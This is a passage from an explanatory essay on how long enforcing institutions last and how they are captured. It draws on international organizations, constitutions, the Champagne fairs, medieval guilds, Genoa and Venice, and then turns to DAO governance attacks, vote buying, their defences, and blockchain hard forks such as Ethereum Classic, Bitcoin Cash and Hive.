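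## How long enforcing institutions have lasted and what ended them

The Gujarat trial ran for two years and the laws on AI audits are newer still, so neither can show whether honest enforcement lasts. Researchers have used the longer records of older institutions to count how often institutions end and to argue about why.

### International organizations

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 39 per cent of them (218) no longer existed. The defunct organizations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within 20 years.

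| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor took over some or all of its functions | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It fell out of use | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or joined one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Successions and mergers are a kind of replacement, although the members usually moved together instead of leaving one at a time. Organizations that fell out of use had decayed, often because members stopped sending money or staff. The table has no category for capture. If a few powerful members take over an organization and run it for their own benefit, it may still meet every year and so appear in the data as a survivor.

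Many of the endings came during wars and other upheavals. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organizations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. Technical and scientific organizations were about 40 per cent less likely to end in a given year than economic ones. Security organizations were about 80 per cent more likely than economic ones to end without a merger or successor.

The organizations that last longest may be the ones with the least to enforce. The Universal Postal Union, which dates from 1874, mostly helps states do something they already want to do, and they have little to gain by cheating on postal standards. A state may gain much more by breaking an arms agreement.

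Organizations with more members also lasted longer, but this could be because successful organizations attract members. The First World War provides a better test, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni could compare memberships from before the war. The 31 organizations that survived it had an average of 14 members in 1914, and the 16 that didn't had an average of 7. But many of those that ended were European, so location may explain part of the difference.

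*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure often makes no difference to how long an international organization lasts, while several departures raise the risk that it will end. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the remaining members sometimes make reforms that strengthen the organization. In these cases, an important member's exit can itself work as a complaint, although Hirschman worried that exit would remove the members most likely to complain.

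### Survival on paper

Some organizations survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organizations since 1950 and classified about 52 per cent as functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which still exist but show little activity. Counting only the dead organizations would miss almost four-fifths of the failures. Organizations were more likely to stay active if their staff were talented and could make policy independently.

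An organization can also survive by changing hands. European powers set up a commission in 1856 to keep the lower Danube open to shipping. It had its own ships, police and courts, and collected dues from passing vessels. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks its authority and expertise helped it survive the First World War. But Germany, Austria, Turkey and Russia lost their places on it after the war, so the commission that continued until 1939 served a different group of states.

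National constitutions don't last long either. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half last more than 19 years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), treated ambitious leaders as a principal threat and found that wars and other crises also destabilize constitutions. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in adopting them and if they are detailed and fairly easy to amend. The US constitution, the oldest still in force, seems to have none of these advantages. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) quotes a description of it as the work of "a small group of men who ignored their mandate".

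A constitution's lifespan is also a poor measure of whether anyone obeys it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 stayed in force for 41 years, but the government did not keep its promise of freedom of speech.

An institution can weaken because people expect it to end soon. If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, the risk that one will end averages about 3.6 per cent a year. If the inspector in the earlier example would lose his job whenever the constitution ended, the job's value to him would fall from 360 to about 263, and the penalty needed to keep him honest would rise from 140 to about 237.

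### Judges without police

Survival data can't show what kept an institution honest while it lasted. Economic historians have argued for decades about what did so at the Champagne fairs. From about 1180 to the 1290s, merchants from Flanders, Italy and elsewhere met at six fairs a year in a county east of Paris to trade cloth for spices and other luxuries. Many bought on credit or promised to deliver goods later, and a merchant could break his word by going home without paying or delivering.

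Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a judge with no police could keep such merchants honest:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to check whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. If both have clean records, they trade.
3. A victim of cheating can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the check first.
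4. The judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records his failure, and other traders will then refuse to deal with him.

For example, suppose an honest deal earns each trader 10, cheating an honest partner earns 30, a check costs 2 and a complaint costs 5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the right to go on trading is worth 32. The damages must be at least 20, or cheating will still be profitable, but no more than 32, or the cheat will leave without paying. If the traders met less often and the discount factor fell to 0.7, future trade would be worth less than 19 and no award would deter cheating.

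The judge can also demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report that he has an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues showed that traders may refuse. In their equilibrium, anyone who pays once expects the judge to demand money every time, so he would cheat his next partner and then leave the market. In the example, paying would earn him 28 minus the bribe. If he refuses, he misses one deal but keeps future trade worth 32. The judge would lose a fee by making the threat, so he doesn't make it.

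It is harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide his record. The cheat could then rob another partner and share the proceeds with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues called this the most difficult problem and did not solve it.

### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* that the fairs had no private judges. The counts who ruled Champagne appointed officials called fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could seize goods, levy fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts and church courts. Competition for cases gave these courts a reason to be fair. The private-judge model also drew on the idea that merchants had developed their own law, but Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval trade left little room for one.

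Milgrom and colleagues allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges, so the main disagreement is about force. Edwards and Ogilvie have good evidence that the courts could use force against anyone still in Champagne. It is less clear what made a merchant pay once he had gone home. From about 1260 the wardens could threaten to ban all the merchants of a town whose authorities failed to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the wardens enforced merchants' contracts this way earlier, when the fairs were already flourishing.

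They suggest that debtors paid because anyone who defaulted would have to stay away from the fairs for good to avoid the court. The threat in the 1990 model is similar, since a cheat also loses his future trade, but there he loses it because other merchants refuse to deal with him.

The fairs brought the counts a large income, which gave them a strong reason to protect visitors. In 1148, after a nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair, the count demanded compensation for them and warned that such crimes would ruin his fairs. The income also meant that the counts had less need to sell special privileges to local merchants.

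Champagne came under the French crown in 1285, when Philip IV became king. In 1291 his officials arrested Italian merchants and freed them only for large payments. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, they arrested the Flemish merchants at a fair and sold their goods. A ban on exporting wool and undyed cloth followed in 1303. The table shows the tax revenue from five of the six fairs.

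| Date | Revenue (livres tournois) |
|---|---|
| About 1275 | 5,800 |
| 1296 | 8,383 |
| 1298–9 | 3,320 |
| About 1310 | 1,760 |

New taxes may have inflated the figure for 1296, but revenue then fell well below its 1270s level. Edwards and Ogilvie reject several other explanations. For example, Italy's cloth industry grew too late to explain the fall, and sea transport was more expensive than land transport at the time. They accept that later wars across Europe made the decline permanent.

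The king's officials could rob merchants partly because they had the same powers that made the courts effective. The Flemish town of Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres in 1297, about three times the previous year's revenue from all five fairs. A ruler who needed money for a war could gain more by seizing the merchants' goods than by waiting for their taxes.

### Merchant guilds and the power to boycott

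Merchants who feared such a ruler could threaten to trade elsewhere. In a 1994 article on merchant guilds, Avner Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that this threat works only if somebody organizes it. Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year from each of 100 merchants and can rob one of them of 50. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing that merchant's future taxes costs him 40 in present value, so the robbery pays. If all 100 merchants stay away for the next year, he loses 800.

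But a boycott makes goods scarce, so a merchant who breaks it can charge high prices. Guilds solved this by punishing members who broke boycotts. In 1358 the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, boycotted Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any town or merchant that broke the boycott. Bruges came to terms two years later.

Sheilagh Ogilvie's 2011 book on European merchant guilds is less flattering. She collected evidence that guilds kept people out with high fees and rules about family, religion and citizenship, and used their privileges to limit competition. Rulers granted these privileges in return for money and political support. In her view, guilds lasted for centuries because they served merchants and rulers at everyone else's expense. Cowen and Sutter similarly used guilds as an example of protection that turned into exclusion.

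Greif and his co-authors argued that monopoly profits at home helped guilds enforce boycotts abroad, because members had more to lose if they were expelled. On this account, the guild's power to restrain a ruler depends on the same privileges that harm outsiders, so evidence of restricted entry doesn't settle the dispute by itself.

The Champagne fairs suggest that merchants could sometimes get protection without such privileges. The counts offered it to all visitors, and most groups of merchants, including the Flemish, never had their own courts there. This left the merchants exposed when the ruler changed, but a stronger guild might not have helped them. Flemish merchants had boycotted the fairs in 1262 after a toll collector mistreated them. A boycott can deter a ruler who wants the merchants' trade, but by 1297 the French king was trying to hurt Flanders.

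### Institutions that alter their own conditions

The Champagne fairs ended because of a change from outside. Greif and the political scientist David Laitin proposed in 2004 that an institution can also, over decades, change the conditions it depends on, even though people take those conditions as given from one year to the next. The institution reinforces itself if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people will keep following its rules, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

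The judge without police illustrates both possibilities. With a discount factor of 0.8, any award between 20 and 32 keeps traders honest. If his success attracts more trade and merchants deal with each other more often, the discount factor might rise to 0.85. Future trade would then be worth about 45, so awards up to about that amount would work. But if greater trust leads to larger deals that raise the gain from cheating from 20 to 40 while ordinary profits stay the same, no award will work at the original discount factor. This change can go unnoticed for years, because everyone stays honest until the gain from cheating passes 32.

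Greif and Laitin's main historical example compares Genoa and Venice. Powerful clans fought for control of Genoa in the twelfth century. From 1194 the Genoese hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers and judges. If one clan tried to seize power, he could side with its rivals. This kept the clans in balance but gave them no reason to disarm. Each continued to gather followers and fortify its houses in case the balance failed, so the podestà had to restrain ever stronger clans. The system ended in 1339, and more civil conflict followed.

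Venice also had rival clans, but its rules made clan membership less useful. Venice limited how many members of one family could sit on a council and used lotteries in choosing officials. Noble families could share in the profits of government without belonging to a strong clan, so they had less reason to build one. The republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797.

The comparison between Venice and Genoa supports the idea that guards who keep rivals in balance may fail if the rivals keep arming. However, two cities are a small sample, and Venice's lagoon also made it easier to defend. Genoa's system lasted for about 145 years, with some interruptions, so an institution that undermines itself can still outlive most constitutions. Venice's stability did not benefit everyone. Capture by insiders can also reinforce itself, as when Venice's leading families made membership of the Great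 Council largely hereditary from 1297 and later restricted access to the most profitable trade.

The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, because a historian who knows that an institution collapsed can usually find something the institution had weakened. A fairer test would measure the underlying condition before the collapse. For example, the number of armed followers each Genoese clan had in 1250 should help predict when the podestà would lose control.

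### Failures that left few records

Historians know most about institutions that lasted long enough to leave archives. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticized earlier research for studying mainly successful organizations, since features they share may be just as common among failures. Her data include many failures but cover only organizations that had a secretariat and regular meetings. Agreements that collapsed before reaching that stage don't appear, so the 39 per cent failure rate in her data probably understates how often attempts at cooperation between states fail.

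Court enforcement is also better documented than informal enforcement. Courts leave charters, seals and accounts, but a merchant who quietly refuses to deal with a known cheat leaves no record. Edwards and Ogilvie acknowledge that informal enforcement almost certainly existed at the Champagne fairs. The surviving documents show that public courts existed there too, but not how much they contributed to honest trading.

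Capture is the hardest failure to count because the organization or its successor often keeps the archive, and the people in control have little reason to record what they took. Researchers can estimate how many organizations closed in a given decade, but nobody has a comparable figure for how many stayed open but stopped serving the people they were supposed to protect.

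## Governance attacks on blockchain organizations

Blockchains make cases of capture easier to count, because the public ledger shows which accounts voted and where the money went. A blockchain can store programs, called smart contracts, that carry out their instructions automatically. Compound, for example, is a lending service whose smart contracts hold borrowers' collateral and allow its sale if a loan becomes too risky. Smart contracts can't be bribed, but someone has to be able to correct their mistakes and update their rules, and whoever can do that controls enforcement.

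In many projects this power belongs to a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, whose members vote on changes to the code and on how to spend a shared treasury. One person can open any number of accounts, so DAOs usually count governance tokens instead of people. These tokens are digital assets that carry voting rights, much like company shares. Founders typically give some tokens to early users and reserve others for developers and investors, after which anyone can buy them. DAOs manage over $13.6 billion, according to *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025).

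*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. In half of them, members cast their votes on the blockchain itself, and a smart contract carries out whatever passes. In the other half, they vote on a separate website, and a small trusted group carries out the result.

When a smart contract carries out a vote, no judge or official reviews the decision before it takes effect. Courts can step in afterwards, but members are often anonymous and may live anywhere, and it is often unclear what they legally owe each other. This leaves room for governance attacks, in which someone uses an organization's own voting rules to seize its assets or take control of it against the interest of most members. In Hurwicz's terms, the code blocks illegal moves, so the attacker looks for a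 legal move that the code's designers did not foresee.

### What a takeover costs

An attack is profitable if the assets that a vote controls are worth more than the net cost of winning that vote. The net cost is usually less than the price of the tokens, because the attacker can sell them afterward. The attacker loses only what the tokens drop in value before the sale, plus trading fees and any interest on loans.

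Suppose a DAO has assets of $100 million, its tokens are worth $200 million, and 10 per cent of them normally vote. An attacker who buys just over $20 million of tokens from people who don't vote can outvote everyone who does. If the tokens lose half their value after he takes the assets, he loses about $10 million on his tokens and comes out about $90 million ahead.

| Share of tokens that normally vote | Tokens the attacker must buy | His gain if tokens lose half their value | His gain if tokens become worthless |
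|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $99 million | $98 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $90 million | $80 million |
| 25% | $50 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| 40% | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |

A large purchase would also push up the price, an effect the table leaves out. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) compared the tokens for sale on one large exchange with the votes in 26 DAOs. Only two had enough tokens for sale to match the average turnout. But an attacker can also buy on other exchanges or borrow tokens.

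A failed attack can be cheap because the attacker can resell his tokens. If buying and reselling them cost the attacker in the example a total of $1 million, an attack would be worth trying whenever its chance of success was above about one in 90.

Members have much weaker reasons to defend the treasury. Someone with $2,000 of tokens would lose $1,000 in the attack, but she holds only a ten-thousandth of the votes needed to stop it. Reading every proposal takes time and voting on a blockchain usually requires a fee, so she does better by leaving the work to others, like the neighbours who stopped paying their guard.

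### Four attacks

Beanstalk issues a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value. On 17 April 2022, as Feichtinger and colleagues describe, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction and used it to obtain two-thirds of the votes. Beanstalk's rules allowed a majority that large to carry out a proposal immediately in an emergency, so nobody else had time to vote. The attacker made about $76 million, and the total damage was about $182 million. The emergency rule was safe only if the people with two-thirds of the votes had a lasting stake in Beanstalk, and the attacker had none.

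Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. On 20 May 2023, an attacker took control of it through a proposal that closely resembled one its members had already accepted. After members approved the proposal, the attacker replaced the proposal's code. The new code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes, when everyone else had about 700,000. It also gave the attacker access to tokens that members had deposited. The attacker later proposed handing back control, and that proposal passed.

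Higher turnout might not have saved Tornado Cash, because the members who voted had approved the proposal. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that approval rates in DAOs are generally high and that the option the proposer votes for has an advantage. Poorly informed voters may be deferring to the proposer, but proposers also add their own votes and may mostly propose things that already have support.

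In July 2024, Compound's tokenholders voted on Proposal 289, a plan to put 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme run by a group of large holders. Two similar proposals had already failed, but each new one drew fewer votes against it. According to Pahari and colleagues, the third received 682,191 votes in favour, 82 per cent of them in the last 34 minutes or so, and passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The group had borrowed about 118,000 of its tokens from Compound itself.

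Turnout in recent Compound votes had averaged roughly 510,000 tokens, or about 5 per cent of the 10 million in existence. Opponents of Proposal 289 cast more than 630,000 votes, exceeding the usual total turnout, but still lost. The tokens behind the winning votes were worth about $33 million, more than the amount requested, but the buyers still owned most of them afterwards. Within days they dropped the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders. Compound then gave a guardian the power to veto proposals.

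The attack on BonkDAO in July 2026 needed much less money. BonkDAO holds the funds of BONK, a cryptocurrency based on a dog meme, and a proposal could pass with the support of only 1 per cent of all tokens. On 30 June an anonymous account proposed a new system of governance. The attached code would send 4.4 trillion BONK, worth about $20 million, to another account.

The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that a third account gathered the necessary votes on 4 and 5 July and cast them on 6 July, using 882 billion BONK, just enough to pass the proposal. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, only six others voted, and more than 18,000 eligible members did not. The money left the treasury automatically, and about an hour later the account began selling its voting tokens.

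The analysis firm Chainalysis traced $8 million of token purchases, plus some borrowing, while *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026) puts the purchases at about $4 million. If 4.4 trillion BONK were worth $20 million, the 882 billion used in the vote were worth about $4 million. On either estimate, the attacker would have made a large profit even if the purchased tokens had become worthless.

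### Theft or takeover?

Some commentators denied that anyone had stolen from BonkDAO, since the buyer had followed its rules. Phil Fogel, co-founder of a risk infrastructure firm, told Castro that it was "a hostile takeover of an entity trading below its liquidation value". The lawyer Patrick Quinn replied that a court could still find the transfer abusive. Under corporate law, a court would almost certainly cancel a shareholder vote to pay the company's money to one of the shareholders. But members of a DAO might first have to prove that the attacker owed them a duty, which is harder if the DAO has never adopted the legal form of a company.

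DigixDAO's treasury was also worth more than all its tokens, and its members voted to dissolve it. Unlike BonkDAO's attacker, who took everything, the majority did not profit at the minority's expense, because the treasury went to all token holders in proportion to their holdings.

Takeovers have continued since. In August 2026, an attacker spent about $951 on tokens of the lending project Term Labs and took about $8.5 million, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. In October, EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reported a blockchain researcher's claim that a last-minute vote had given an attacker control of another lending project, with about $1 million at stake.

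Hifi's weakness was visible beforehand. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data from March 2024, its average turnout was 2 per cent of all tokens, nobody could cancel a proposal, and three accounts each held enough tokens to outvote everyone registered to vote. But most other DAOs in the data also had nobody who could cancel a proposal, and many of them have had no known takeover.

### Who votes

Across the 26 DAOs, Feichtinger and colleagues found that members used only about 5 per cent of all tokens in an average vote. Many DAOs let members assign their votes to a delegate, and in three of the 26 a single delegate controlled a majority of the assigned votes.

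Voting power in the largest DAOs is also concentrated. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that in four of them, the three or four largest holders could decide almost every vote. This partly protects a DAO from outsiders, since large holders have a lot to lose and an attacker has to outvote them. The paper estimated that buying enough tokens to change most results would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Proposal 289 passed at Compound, one of the four, with votes worth about $33 million. A DAO's protection can shrink quickly when its token price falls or its large holders don't vote.

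Large holders can also capture a DAO themselves. Gafni cites research finding that the people who develop and maintain the project held a majority of votes in over 7.5 per cent of DAOs, and had decided at least one vote alone in over 21 per cent. In more than 14 per cent of votes, the balance of power had shifted shortly beforehand, though some of those shifts may have resulted from ordinary trading.

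### Buying votes without buying tokens

An attacker can also buy members' votes without buying their tokens. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example offers members 1 per cent of the value of their tokens. The member with $2,000 of tokens would get $20. If the attack succeeds, she loses $1,000 however she votes, so she is better off accepting unless there is more than a 2 per cent chance that her vote decides the result. The attacker could buy the votes attached to $20 million of tokens for $200,000.

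In most public elections, a secret ballot makes vote buying impractical because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) points out that DAO votes lack this protection, since a smart contract can pay people automatically once they have voted as agreed. Open markets for votes, such as Votium, already exist, and most of their trade concerns how projects distribute rewards. Four of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected involved some form of bribery. They also studied a service that rents out votes and found that it had too few available for someone to take over a DAO by renting alone.

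Hidden vote buying would be harder to resist because other members would not know they needed to respond. Researchers have built prototypes of hidden vote-buying systems, but as of 2024 nobody had found one in use.

Delegates might be cheaper to bribe than owners, since many vote with far more tokens than they own and would lose little if the token's price fell. But most delegates act under a public name or a known pseudonym, so they risk losing a valuable position, like the inspectors in Becker and Stigler's model.

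### Defences that keep members in charge

A delay before voting starts would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk, because the attacker had to repay the loan immediately. A second delay, before a decision takes effect, gives members time to withdraw their money. Pahari and colleagues found that nine DAOs in which code carries out the vote lacked this second delay. Delays also slow urgent repairs, and an emergency rule that bypasses them can create Beanstalk's weakness.

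Late surges of votes are easier to deal with. Some DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required number of votes late, and on the last day of voting Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Either rule would probably have stopped Proposal 289. Both rules have few drawbacks and don't give anyone special powers, but only four of the 48 DAOs had one.

Requiring more votes for a proposal to pass makes a takeover more expensive, but it can also leave a DAO unable to act. Abracadabra, a project that once held over $6 billion, voted in October 2026 to close down. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that the proposal passed on its second attempt, after the DAO had cut the required number of votes from 3 billion to 300 million. At that point 300 million tokens were worth about $26,000.

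A DAO can also count only the votes of people who lock up their tokens, so that an attacker can't sell before the price falls. This reduces the attacker's profit but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, he would gain $80 million even if his tokens became worthless. At the exchange Curve, which gives more votes for longer locks, average turnout was 47 per cent of all tokens. But members with locked tokens can't leave quickly if the organization gets worse, and they can still sell their votes. Much of the business on Votium concerns votes over Curve's rewards.

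Giving each person one vote would make it pointless to buy tokens for control. Optimism, another blockchain project, has added a second chamber that works this way. But this defence needs a trusted authority to decide who counts as a person and who may join.

### Vetoes and emergency councils

Many DAOs rely on a small group that can block a proposal after it has passed. Its members usually share control of an account that requires several of their signatures for any action. Pahari and colleagues found that 15 of the 48 DAOs had no such safeguard. In the other 33, a trusted party can overrule the voters or refuse to carry out their decision.

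Giving a trusted party a veto over proposals seems to work. Of ten past attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five failed, and Pahari and colleagues report that in all five a trusted party had the power to block the proposal. At Venus, a proposal to seize control of the treasury won a majority of votes, but the guardian cancelled it. At Yuan Finance, a guardian had the same power but did not use it, and the attack succeeded. Ten cases are too few to show how much protection a veto gives, especially since attackers may avoid DAOs that have one.

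Members can sometimes stop a takeover by voting. On 16 November 2023 an attacker tried to take over Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project, but members narrowly voted down the proposal. A second attacker arrived six days later with more tokens. Members had already started a vote on permanently locking the treasury, and the second attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. Neither side wanted the money locked, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO then handed control to a small group of former contributors.

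A group that can veto a theft can also veto a change that most members want. Electing the group is one way to restrain it. SuperRare, an art marketplace, holds elections for the people who control its shared account and requires candidates to prove their identity, so that members could take them to court if they acted dishonestly. This makes the group more accountable, but the identity requirement relies on the ordinary legal system.

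Small groups also attract thieves. In May 2026 a developer quoted in Protos' *Stake DAO hit by hack as DeFi security confidence hits new low* said that most recent thefts involved privileged accounts, stolen keys or configuration errors. The month before, attackers took about $285 million from Drift and $292 million from Kelp DAO, together almost 30 times what BonkDAO lost. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes both attacks as exploiting weak points in the organizations' governance structures.

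Outsiders occasionally help stop governance attacks. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance says its security team helped stop a proposal that threatened a $1.2 million treasury, with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). But exchanges hold their customers' tokens and can vote with them, as several did during the 2020 takeover of the Steem blockchain.

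### How votes can concentrate power

Power can also pass to a small group through a series of ordinary votes, without any outside attack. Gafni studied what happens when members can vote to replace the voting rule itself. In the basic version, each member is equally likely to be for or against any future proposal and cares only about getting her way. The five neighbours can illustrate the process:

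1. They begin with majority rule among all five, under which each gets her way about 69 per cent of the time.
2. Three of them propose that only they should vote from now on. This would raise their share to 75 per cent and lower the other two's to 50 per cent. The three have a majority, so it passes.
3. Two of the three then propose a rule under which either of them can pass any proposal alone. Each would still get her way 75 per cent of the time, so they have no reason to object.
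4. One of the two proposes that she alone should decide everything. Under the new rule her own vote is enough.

Gafni proved that in this version every voting rule except one-person rule can be replaced, and that some series of changes always leads to one-person rule. The result depends on members accepting changes that leave them no better off, as in the third step. If they reject such changes, some forms of shared power are stable. The members in Gafni's model also don't think ahead, but real members might refuse the second step if they foresaw the fourth. And if members care about making good decisions as well as getting their way, a larger group can stay in charge, because a group may judge better than one person.

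The two neighbours who lose their votes in the second step cannot leave, because the model allows change only through the voting rule. Members of a real DAO can sell their tokens, and sometimes they can copy the whole project and continue without the majority.

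## Hard forks as a test of exit

A hard fork changes a blockchain's rules in a way that is incompatible with the old ones, so members who disagree with the majority can continue on a separate chain. Coin holders normally keep their balances on both chains, so they can leave without giving up their savings, which few members of other institutions can do. If exit can restrain the people who run an institution, it should do so here.

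### What a fork copies

A fork copies the software and the whole record of transactions and balances. *Patterns for Blockchain Data Migration* (2019) notes that the fork happens at a chosen block number and costs nothing, but any computer that misses the update is left out of the new chain.

A fork can't copy the users or the exchanges where they trade coins, and normally only one chain keeps the name. It also can't copy assets outside the blockchain, such as the dollars behind a stablecoin, which is a token that its issuer promises to redeem, usually for a dollar. A split creates two copies of each token, but the issuer still has only one dollar for each pair, so it has to choose which copy to honour.

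In September 2022, Ethereum stopped using miners, the people who add blocks to a ledger by doing expensive computation. Some miners carried on with the old method on a separate chain. Tether and Circle, the two largest stablecoin issuers, had already said they would support only the main chain, so nothing backed the copies of their tokens on the miners' chain.

### Why people follow each other

*The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) models how miners choose a chain and assumes that a coin is worth more when more miners work on its chain. A miner should stay if she expects the others to stay and move if she expects them all to move, because a coin that only she mines is worthless. Even a meaningless signal can cause a split if miners all expect each other to react to it. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (2019) describes a similar game that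 includes users, who also care which chain other users choose.

Bitcoin split by accident on 11 March 2013, when miners running version 0.8 of the software accepted a block that version 0.7 rejected. Nobody wanted two chains, but people had to agree on which one to abandon. By convention they should have kept the longer chain, which was the 0.8 chain. But some developers preferred the 0.7 chain, because keeping the 0.8 chain would have meant a hard fork.

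The operator of BTC Guild, a large pool of miners, wrote in a chat that he could "single handedly" give 0.7 the majority of computing power. He switched, and the others followed. Restoring a single chain took eight hours, and miners lost the rewards for more than 24 blocks. During the split, the price of a bitcoin fell from about $48 to $36.

Splits can also last because a miner may own coins that exist on only one chain. Suppose there are ten equal miners, and a coin is worth $1 for each miner on its chain. Six of them have moved to a new chain that leaves out some recent blocks. One of the remaining four expects to mine two more coins before she sells everything. Each will be worth $4 if she stays and $7 if she moves, so moving gains her $6. But she also has eight coins from the blocks that the new chain left out, and each loses $1 if she moves. Her older coins exist on both chains, and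 their total value doesn't change. She is therefore $2 better off staying.

### Ethereum and The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth roughly $50 million. Under the fund's code, the attacker could not withdraw the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

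On 20 July a hard fork moved the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it. Holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part in an informal vote beforehand, and 87 per cent of the ether voted was in favour. Opponents thought nobody should rewrite the record, even to undo a theft. They continued to use the old software, under which the attacker kept his coins, and their chain became known as Ethereum Classic. Within days the exchange Poloniex began trading its currency, so miners could sell what they earned on that chain.

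According to Biais and colleagues, a coin on Ethereum Classic cost about 3.5 per cent as much as one on Ethereum in January 2018, and the chain had about 5 per cent as much computing power. Ethereum Classic paid miners 4 coins per block at the time and Ethereum paid 3, so a block on Ethereum Classic earned them about 4.7 per cent as much. That is close to the ratio of computing power, which suggests that miners chose between the chains based on what they could earn.

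A chain with little computing power is also easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained enough computing power to rewrite parts of Ethereum Classic's record and spend the same coins twice. The dissenters had kept the original record but lost the Ethereum name, most of the users and the security that came with them.

### Bitcoin's block-size dispute

Bitcoin's rules limited each block to one megabyte, which restricted the number of payments the network could handle. Larger blocks would have allowed more payments, but they would also have made it more expensive to run a full node, a computer that checks every block and rejects any that break the rules. Many companies and miners wanted larger blocks, while many users worried that only large firms would then be able to check what miners were doing.

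In May 2017, companies and mining pools with more than 80 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power signed the New York Agreement. They planned to adopt an upgrade called SegWit, which made room for more payments, and then double the block size in November. Some users had already announced that from 1 August their nodes would reject blocks from miners who did not support SegWit. Miners began to support it shortly before that date, but they had also promised to do so in the agreement, so it is hard to say how much the users' threat mattered.

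The failure of the agreement's second part, an increase in block size, is better evidence of users' power. Many users refused to accept larger blocks, and in November the organizers cancelled the increase, saying they had not built enough consensus. Some supporters of larger blocks had already left on 1 August to start Bitcoin Cash.

After the cancellation, many miners moved to Bitcoin Cash. Its computing power rose from less than a fifth of Bitcoin's in early November to about the same level on 12 November, but miners soon went back to the coin that paid better. Equal computing power had not made the two coins equally valuable, although in Biais and colleagues' model miners give a coin its value.

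Other motives in the model seem to have played a part in Bitcoin's hard forks. Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019) argue in *Blockchains, Coordination, and Forks* that miners wanted both to coordinate with others and to protect what they already owned on a chain.

### Steem and Hive

Steem is a social media blockchain on which popular posts earn coins. Coin holders elect 20 block producers, who run the servers and can change the rules if 17 of them agree. Each holder can give the full weight of her coins to up to 30 candidates, so a group that votes together can fill every seat.

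In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc., the company behind Steem. The purchase included coins the company had mined around Steem's launch, which *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts at about 20 per cent of the supply. Steemit had promised never to vote with these coins. In late February Steem's block producers changed the software so that Sun could neither vote with the coins nor move them, although he had not yet misused them.

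On 2 March, new candidates replaced all 20 producers within an hour and lifted the restrictions. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex had together committed over 42 million coins to voting. Many of these coins belonged to customers, some of whom opposed Sun. A Huobi executive later said that Sun had told the exchange that hackers were attacking the network, without mentioning that the frozen coins were his.

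Binance soon promised to withdraw its votes, and the old community won back up to ten seats, enough to block changes but not to make them. When Sun's side pulled ahead again, the community left. On 20 March it launched Hive, which copied Steem's record without Sun's coins. Hive also gave nothing to many people who had voted for Sun's candidates, mostly members of Steem's Korean community, so the people who left used the fork to punish their opponents as well as to escape.

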